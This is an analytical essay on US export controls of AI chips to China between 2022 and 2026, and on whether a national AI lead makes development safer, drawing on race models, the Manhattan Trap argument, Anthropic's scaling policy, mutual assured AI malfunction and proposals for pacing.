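| April 2025 | Required export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets | Announced tariffs on most of the world two days before |
| October 2025 | Announced much wider controls on rare earths | Extended its trade blacklist to more than 20,000 more companies |

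China's measures were not always clearly retaliation for the chip controls. Chinese regulators cited cybersecurity when they banned Micron's chips, but according to Time, Chinese diplomats privately admitted that the ban was retaliation for the October 2022 rules. The Wire China (2025) says the rules set off a cycle of retaliation over minerals. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* dates the first direct exchange of this kind to December 2024, when China also first aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone. Asia Society attributes the April 2025 licence requirements to the chip controls, but the tariffs explain their timing better.

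Fortune (2023) reported that Sullivan called the first mineral controls "self-defeating" because they would make other countries find new suppliers. An official who believes this will expect retaliation to fade, so going ahead with more US controls shows only that he would accept consequences he thinks are small.

The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023 because they still allowed chips that calculated just as fast as the banned ones but exchanged data more slowly, and Nvidia had designed such chips for Chinese customers. This time officials clearly expected a bad reaction, tried to reduce the tension and accepted what remained. Axios' *Biden's team to announce new export limits on AI chips to China* (2023) reports that three cabinet members had visited China that summer, partly to explain the American approach in person. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had also said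 in a speech that the United States didn't want to "decouple" the two economies.

The same is true of the controls of 2 December 2024, which came well after China had shown it was ready to use its minerals as leverage. China replied within a day with its first outright ban on exporting such minerals to the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that China was the largest source of most of the materials involved, which are used in military equipment and consumer goods.

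### Making allies share the tension

The United States couldn't hold China back alone, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also make chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 BIS restricted about 11 tools that only American companies made at the time. Estevez expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow, and called the American rules a "down payment" to show that the United States had "skin in the game". When a reporter asked why allies should accept lost sales without compensation, he answered that China's military advances threatened them too.

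Estevez denied coercing anyone, but he had some leverage. The United States claimed the right to control foreign-made goods that depended on American technology, and he offered to exempt countries that adopted similar rules. He also thought some governments liked having the United States play "the bad guy". Japan and the Netherlands both adopted controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

The two governments may have agreed because they wanted China to stay behind, or because a quarrel with Washington looked worse than one with Beijing. Either way, they accepted some risk of Chinese retaliation to protect a lead that is mostly American. A government will accept more tension when its allies bear part of the consequences.

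The Biden administration went much further in its last weeks. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported plans to cap AI chip sales to countries worldwide, especially in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. At the time, the best Chinese chips were about five years behind the best available. The plan became the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes Sullivan as saying that America was the leading power in AI "and we intend to keep it that way". The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker replied that banning exports to China made sense but restricting about 120 other countries was harder to justify.

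The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. The withdrawal avoided friction with dozens of countries, but it also gave up a measure meant to protect the American lead. It doesn't show that Trump's officials cared more about good relations than about the lead, since they had announced tariffs on many of the same countries a month earlier. They may have wanted American companies to sell more chips.

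### The 2025 truce

The worst clash came that autumn, when the Trump administration extended the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. The extension covered companies at least half-owned by those already on the list and added more than 20,000 firms, according to The Wire China (2025). China then announced its October controls on rare earths. A former White House adviser warned that these could "forbid any country on Earth from participating in the modern economy" (Ma (2025), in *China's rare earth controls can 'forbid any country on Earth from participating*).

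Trump and Xi met at the end of October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rare earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended the extension of the Entity List for the same period.

American officials probably misjudged how strongly China would respond. If they had expected such a strong response and thought the extension was worth it, they would have had little reason to suspend it within weeks. They may instead have planned to trade it away from the start, but CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* gives some support to the idea that they misjudged. It found significant gaps in what the government knew about its dependence on Chinese supplies, especially of critical minerals, and urged the Commerce Department to lead a study of how China might react to future controls. If the government needs such a study, it probably hasn't been assessing the risk of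 retaliation accurately.

The truce suggests a limit to the tension the administration would accept. The administration gave up its newest restriction when China threatened the supply of rare earths, but kept the older controls on the best chips, even though China had objected to those for three years.

All of this was economic retaliation, which is near the bottom of the scale from lost cooperation to war. The chip controls don't show whether a government that backs down over rare earths would also back down in a military crisis, or would fight because it thought more was at stake. American officials never faced a choice in which one more restriction clearly raised the chance of war, and if they thought they did, they haven't said so.

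### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025, after the truce, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful enough to train and run advanced AI models, and the old rules would have kept it out of China. It is two generations behind Nvidia's leading products, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, which adds that the administration never agreed to sell China the generation in between.

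In January 2026, BIS formally replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Exports to China couldn't exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers or reduce the supply available to them. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China.

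This decision is the most revealing in the series because the government relaxed a control it had justified as a way to protect the lead. The decision has two main defences.

One explanation for the chip sales is that they keep trade relations calm. If China can buy some of the chips it wants, it has less reason to cut off rare earths again. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, and Trump announced the sales after a summit with Xi, so keeping trade calm was probably part of the motive. If so, the United States gave up a little of its lead to avoid tension.

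The other defence is that the sales keep China dependent on American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Every H200 sold is one less order for a Chinese chipmaker, and developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. On this account, the United States gave up nothing, because selling chips helps it stay ahead.

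Whether selling chips to China helps the American lead depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise use. If they could get Chinese chips that were nearly as good, an H200 would add little to their AI and take revenue from a Chinese chipmaker. If they couldn't, the H200 would mainly help them catch up with American developers. Members of Congress had made the second argument in the summer of 2025 about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The Hill quotes two senior Democrats who accused the administration of using export controls as a "bargaining chip" and warned that this would signal that "critical guardrails are up for negotiation".

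The two defences also conflict. China is unlikely to be grateful for chips meant to keep it dependent, and American officials had said openly that the chips would strengthen the American side.

China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to support its own chipmakers, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible by mid-July 2026. In August, China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent but made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thought this was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the market.

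Both defences did badly in practice, because China can't become dependent on chips it refuses to import, and an offer it mostly turns down gives it little reason to keep trade calm. Permission to buy may still have mattered to Beijing as a sign of respect, or as a precedent for asking for better chips. China's refusal is also evidence of what it was willing to give up, as it accepted slower progress in AI now to be less exposed to American pressure later.

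### What the House found

On 19 November 2026, Congress published the best evidence so far of how much of the US lead in AI the administration was ready to give up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

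The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. But the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so officials didn't always overrule the Pentagon.

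Mast, who chairs the committee and has called China a "supervillain", had an interest in making the approvals look reckless. The records also mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Far fewer chips reached Chinese companies. Around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that equals only 96,000 chips, so one quarter's sales can't account for most of the stock in Hong Kong. Either customers paid for many of the chips at other times, Nvidia hadn't yet counted them as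 sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

The approvals are better evidence of officials' willingness than the deliveries. Officials authorised nearly 900,000 chips that could have helped Chinese developers, but China stopped most of them. If officials guessed that China would do so, however, they could offer the chips as a gesture without expecting to give up much of the lead.

Most American voters would probably have disliked the decision but liked its purpose. American Compass had found majority support for both a total ban on chip sales and more economic cooperation with China.

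### Tightening again

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration announced new restrictions. They increase scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and limit sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Without such a limit, a Chinese developer can rent abroad the computing power it isn't allowed to buy.

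The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said that demand from other customers was strong enough to make up for it. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but didn't say what they would be.

The officials announced the restrictions days before a summit, so they probably expected the other side to be angry. They may have thought the restrictions were worth the trouble, or wanted something to bargain with. The day after the announcement, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason, so it isn't clear whether American pressure or Chinese refusals ended the trade.

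Since 2022, American policy has moved back and forth between confrontation and compromise. Within 14 months, Trump's administration alone extended the Entity List, suspended the extension, approved sales of the H200 chip and restricted remote access. Either its officials changed how much tension they would accept for a lead in AI, or they changed their beliefs about what each step would achieve as often as they changed policy.

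### Refusing to slow down at home

The White House has been more consistent about the speed of American AI development. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI because he thought it could make the United States less competitive with China. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted on Sen. Jim Banks's website. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked but did not require companies to share advanced models before release.

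If Bessent is right that China will discuss AI only because America is ahead, slowing down would also reduce American influence over China.

Safety rules for American companies, unlike chip controls, wouldn't have provoked Beijing. Yet the administration was reluctant to impose rules that might slow American developers and willing to sell China chips that might help it catch up. Those positions are consistent if officials believed, like Kessler, that the sales would strengthen American technology. Pressure on the administration may also have mattered. China could respond to chip controls by withholding rare earths, but the large majority of Americans who preferred safety rules to speed couldn't apply comparable pressure, because few of them would base their vote on the issue.

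## Does a larger lead make AI development safer?

A larger lead can make AI development safer, but only if the leader uses it to be careful and gaining it doesn't make the rival much more hostile. People who argue for a lead on safety grounds usually explain how it would allow more caution, but they say less about whether the leader would actually be cautious or how the rival would react.

### How a lead could buy time

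A developer that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous system without being overtaken, but one that is level with its rival may decide not to stop because it would fall behind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 10% chance that its next system will cause a catastrophe, and thinks a year of testing would reduce this to 4%. It also thinks being overtaken by a rival would be as bad as a catastrophe. If the developer is far ahead, a year's delay might create only a 5% chance of being overtaken. The total chance of a bad outcome is then about 9%, less than the 10% without testing, so it should test. If it is barely ahead and the delay creates a 15% chance of being overtaken, the total is about 18%, so it should go ahead without testing, even though it cares just as much about safety.

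Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the former official who criticised the approvals of chip sales to China, applies this reasoning to countries. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he argues that the United States should maximise its lead by keeping American chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and AI models from China. He says this would create "the strategic space to regulate domestically" without handing China the advantage. He wants the government to be able to test advanced models before deployment, as it does with medicines, and wants legal limits on its use of AI to monitor citizens.

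McGuire also thinks that refusing to regulate puts the lead at risk. AI is already unpopular, and he expects public anger to grow as people lose jobs. If politicians wait for a crisis, they may rush through rules that badly damage American companies without protecting people.

His argument should appeal to the many Americans who want both the lead and safety rules. But the article doesn't discuss how China would respond to the restrictions, and the lead might not provide much time. McGuire cites two studies that found that the capabilities of the best models double about every four months. At that rate, a country whose models were twice as capable as its rival's would be only four months ahead.

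A national lead also doesn't give any one company time to test. If China is a year behind but another American company is two weeks behind, the leading company will still lose its position if it stops for six months to test. The government could solve this by imposing the same rules on every American developer, so McGuire's plan needs regulation as well as a lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

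A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad each team thinks a rival's success would be. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − lead. It has two options:

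- **Overtake the leader.** The follower's AI then succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − lead, which is also its expected score.
- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets 1 − *e* if it does, so its expected score is *s* × (1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the follower when *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). This simplifies to *s* being greater than lead ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to lead ÷ *e* before the follower has a reason to overtake it. Since safety can't go above 1,

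leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 from overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake. If the leader raised safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and letting the leader win only 0.3, so the follower would overtake.

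A lead of 0.2 means that the follower must take 0.2 less care than the leader to catch up. These figures don't measure anything in the real world, so this lead doesn't mean that the leader's models are 20% better.

The model supports the claim that a lead gives a team time to take precautions. If two teams are evenly matched and there is any enmity between them, they take no precautions. A team can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity, and a larger lead doesn't make it any safer.

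### When hostility grows with the lead

Governments can't usually change the lead without also affecting the rivalry. Suppose a country starts with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and then adopts a policy that increases its lead to 0.3:

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival doesn't mind | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
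| The rival becomes more hostile | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival becomes much more hostile | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The policy makes AI safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. For example, if the lead grows by 50%, AI is no safer if enmity also grows by 50%, and less safe if enmity doubles.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. In their model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. But if sharing discoveries halves both enmity and the lead, safety does not change.

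Nobody has measured whether American chip controls widened the lead by more than they increased hostility. Since the controls began in 2022, Chinese developers have closed most of the quality gap with American AI systems, and China's retaliation has become more serious. In the model, the worst combination is a smaller lead and a more hostile rival. These changes don't prove that the controls made AI more dangerous, because China might have caught up sooner without them.

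Knowing more about the rival can also raise the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The average chance rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because teams cut corners on safety when they discover they are close in capability. Better measurements of who leads in AI could therefore reassure a country that is far ahead but make a close race more dangerous.

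### Where states differ from the teams

The model rests on several assumptions, and most of them fit states badly:

| Assumption | Does it hold for states? |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI ends the race. | Only if it gives a decisive advantage. If the loser can catch up later, losing is less serious and there is less reason to cut corners. |
| Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. | No. The country in second place can still build an unsafe system, however careful the leader was. |
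| Each team knows how capable the other is. | Not reliably. Governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. |
| More safety always means less speed. | Partly. Testing takes time, but a model that its developers can trust may also be more useful. |
| No team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. | Probably not for everyone. Rendall and colleagues think some officials would risk everyone's death rather than lose. |
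| Lead and enmity don't change during the race. | No. Export controls, spending and diplomacy can change both. |
| A team that is behind can only cut corners or accept defeat. | No. A state can also steal the leader's technology, sabotage it or attack. |

The last of these matters most for whether a larger lead is safer. In the model, a very large lead is ideal because the follower gives up and the leader can take every precaution. But a state that sees no chance of catching up may instead use force to stop the leader.

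### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use that possibility to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They start from two beliefs that anyone favouring such a race must hold: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

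To be decisive, an advantage from AI would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or the losing country could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. If Chinese leaders believe superintelligence could provide such an advantage, an American project close to success threatens their survival and gives them a reason to stop it first, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike.

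Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

1. China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no race to win.
2. The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely to work, because other countries can watch for large data centres, unusual energy use and changes in what researchers are doing.
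3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it needn't attack. But that requires a close race, in which neither country has time to spare for safety.

If they are right, any lead large enough to allow careful testing is also large enough to provoke an attack. Better security doesn't remove the problem. It would preserve the lead by stopping China from keeping up through stolen American models, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

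Even a country that won the race would face two further dangers. An AI system would probably have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. And if the developers did keep control, a few people in a company or a security agency would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced China to protect its democracy could still lose it.

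Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt like the one over AI weapons. These are one country's scores in their example:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table fits their explanation only if the column player's score comes first in each cell.)

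With these scores, holding back is better on average as long as the chance that the rival races is below about 89%. Restraint is so much better than a race in this example that a country should hold back even if it seriously doubts its rival. Katzke and Futerman infer that countries could keep an agreement without being able to check it perfectly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

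### Is the trap as strong as it looks?

The 89% threshold depends on giving a country that holds back alone a score of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it gets if both countries race. That is odd, because Katzke and Futerman also assume that being at a rival's mercy is one of the worst things that can happen to a state. If the score for holding back alone is −10 and the other scores stay the same, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 42%. Agreement is still possible, but each country needs much better evidence about what the other is doing.

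Another of their examples shows why. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States should then build it despite the danger, but should hold back if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to be feasible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from those used for ordinary civilian AI. This is less convincing than their argument about war, because companies develop frontier AI partly for commercial products, and an inspector might see a huge data centre and still not know what its owners were trying to build. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train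 powerful systems with much less computing power. Proposals for agreed pacing face the same problem.

Someone who favours a race could also argue that there is reason to race an unaware rival. China might not be trying to build superintelligence now but might start later, and Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that its government would come to recognise the importance of AGI. The United States could get ahead before then and use its lead to work on safety. Some evidence suggests that China isn't yet alarmed. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are general technologies rather than decisive weapons. But a huge American project is one of the things most likely to alarm China.

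China might also accept defeat rather than attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly doubt that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman reply that leaders might expect to keep a limited attack from turning into a full-scale war. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly fought the one ahead. Players in a game don't risk their own cities, so this is weak evidence of what a government would do.

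None of these replies makes a race safe. The best way out of the trap is to reject the belief in a decisive advantage, which people can do while still wanting to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so their argument doesn't refute McGuire's unless Chinese leaders come to see chip controls as part of a race to superintelligence.

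### Have leaders spent their leads on safety?

Anthropic, an AI company, made the clearest promise to use a lead for safety. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 and replaced it with several narrower ones.

One commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies when the company is in the lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

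Anthropic argues that a company can't make AI safe by stopping development on its own. If careful developers paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's policy therefore relies on the argument that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Under this policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it has no lead.

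The promise has several limits. Williams and Freund call "highly capable" a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It means a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security or the balance of power. The policy doesn't specify how large a significant lead is, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. A company that didn't want to stop could conclude that its competitors were close behind. The promised delay also ends when the lead does, even if no one has shown that the model is safe.

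Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, the situation where the race model predicts the least safety. Anthropic still promises to keep some protections whatever others do, including its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

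The change was smaller than it looked because the earlier commitment also had exceptions. At first, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

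Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, think dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody will follow.

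Anthropic can still choose to pause without a lead, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover. This leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is better evidence than a written promise, since the company may lose sales. But Anthropic can still develop models that it doesn't release, so it may be giving up part of its commercial lead without giving up much of its technical one. McGuire noted before the announcement that leading American developers were already withholding their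 most advanced models because they feared misuse, though no law required them to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He thinks a leading company can more easily get others to copy its safety practices, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a company that gets ahead in order to be careful leaves everyone with less time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this a bad deal if the leader's safety practices are inadequate, as he thinks Anthropic's are. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well.

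How much safety a lead can buy also depends on what the leader does with the time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the effects of two kinds of delay:

- Delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.
- Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks if developers kept it up.

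These estimates come from Lifland's own forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can announce a long delay and gain very little time.

Lifland also thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". If he is right, the United States could use its entire lead for safety and still not have enough time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. A lead of a few months would be far more valuable if Amodei is right.

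The American government has done less than Anthropic to link caution to having a lead. The safety reports that Biden's order required take much less time than stopping to test. Trump treated the American lead as a reason to postpone his own order on AI, whereas McGuire would have said it was a reason to sign.

A government that planned to give up some of its lead for safety could commit to this in advance, for example by requiring three months of testing for the most powerful models whenever American developers were at least a year ahead. Such a rule conflicts with Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, because every month of testing makes the lead smaller than it could have been.

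## How could the danger from the rivalry be contained?

Two countries that both want to lead in AI have two main ways to try to keep their rivalry from ending in war or a reckless rush. They can deter each other from trying to dominate, though this is still mostly a theory, or they can agree on limits and on what to do when something goes wrong. Countries have begun to make such agreements, but the United States and China have so far agreed on little that would require either to give up any of its lead.

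### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, sets out the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for dominance through superintelligence, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the worst case, fire missiles at a data centre.

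Katzke and Futerman assume the same readiness to attack, but they treat it as the main danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will stop the race from starting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes MAIM in other ways, accepts that a working deterrent would prevent a race. In a race, each side tries to speed up and to slow the other down, but under mutual deterrence both slow down because a project that gets too far ahead risks being attacked.

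For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals have to see the bid, be able to damage it, and convince the other side that they would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government planning a bid thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will notice, a 70% chance that a rival who notices will dare to attack, and a 50% chance that the attack will work. The chance of successful sabotage is then only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. If the government values success at 100 points and counts sabotage as a loss of 50, the bid is worth 0.72 × 100 − 0.28 × 50 = 58 points on average, so the government should go ahead. To deter it, the chance of successful sabotage would have to be above two thirds. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be above about 87%.

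### Can rivals see it, break it and be believed?

Rivals can see a huge data centre without knowing what it is for. A better sign of a bid for dominance might be the use of AI systems to help design their successors, but satellites can't detect that work because it happens inside a developer's software.

Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Hong Kong that AI has begun to improve itself, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A threat of sabotage can deter developers only if they know what would trigger it. If Xue is right, they have already crossed one of the most obvious lines, apparently without any government publicly threatening sabotage over it.

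Damaging a project is probably easier than stopping it permanently, because a developer can restore a model from a copy and buy new chips. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress for good, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. A delay could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer. If the saboteur used it only to catch up, the race would resume with the two governments closer in capability and less trusting of each other.

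The threat's credibility depends on the method of attack. States already carry out cyberattacks on each other, so a threat to corrupt a training run is credible, but a threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is much less so. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China couldn't have hit back with nuclear weapons.

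*Against racing to AGI* points out that if leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rely only on the threat of missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Peace would therefore depend on every country leaving its most important AI projects fairly easy to break into. But developers have good reasons to protect their models from thieves, and many of the same protections would keep saboteurs out.

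### A threat to attack first

RAND researchers make a more basic objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack first, to stop a rival from gaining a capability.

That difference matters a lot for stability. A government relying on nuclear retaliation can wait, because its submarines will still be able to strike back later, but one relying on MAIM has to keep judging whether its rival has gone too far. It usually has poor intelligence to go on, and it may think that waiting another month would be fatal. It then has a reason to strike at a project that was never a bid for dominance. The rival also has a reason to hide its work, which makes the intelligence worse.

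Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a dynamic that "may soon exist between major powers", not advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities. They compare themselves to people who discussed mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. States can already carry out cyberattacks and have reasons to threaten a destabilising AI project, so on this view the choice is between managing the danger and ignoring it. The researchers also contrast MAIM with more aggressive ideas, such as seizing a permanent monopoly through superintelligence or disabling the world's AI chips without permission.

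This is a better answer to the charge of warmongering than to RAND's objection. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways of making the dynamic stable, and these have to work in practice. They include telling rivals in advance which projects would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that a project isn't a threat. These measures would help prevent early strikes. But if two governments could agree on what counts as a threat and let each other check, they would already have most of an arms control agreement.

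MAIM may still describe the world better than its critics would like. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was months away from a decisive advantage, they would think about sabotage even if no one had written a theory of it. But the theory gives no assurance that they would stop there, or that they would be right about the company.

### Slowing down together

The other answer is agreement, and its most ambitious version is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. The word appears in the title of a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and of two essays by Amodei. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out that September. Amodei and Sam Altman then published further calls for caution on 30 November, as DonanımHaber reports. In the September essay, Amodei proposes three steps:

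1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate on how fast they make progress.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step would help with the race among American companies. Neither step does much about China, and if only American companies slowed down, they would use up the American lead. The plan therefore can't last without the third step.

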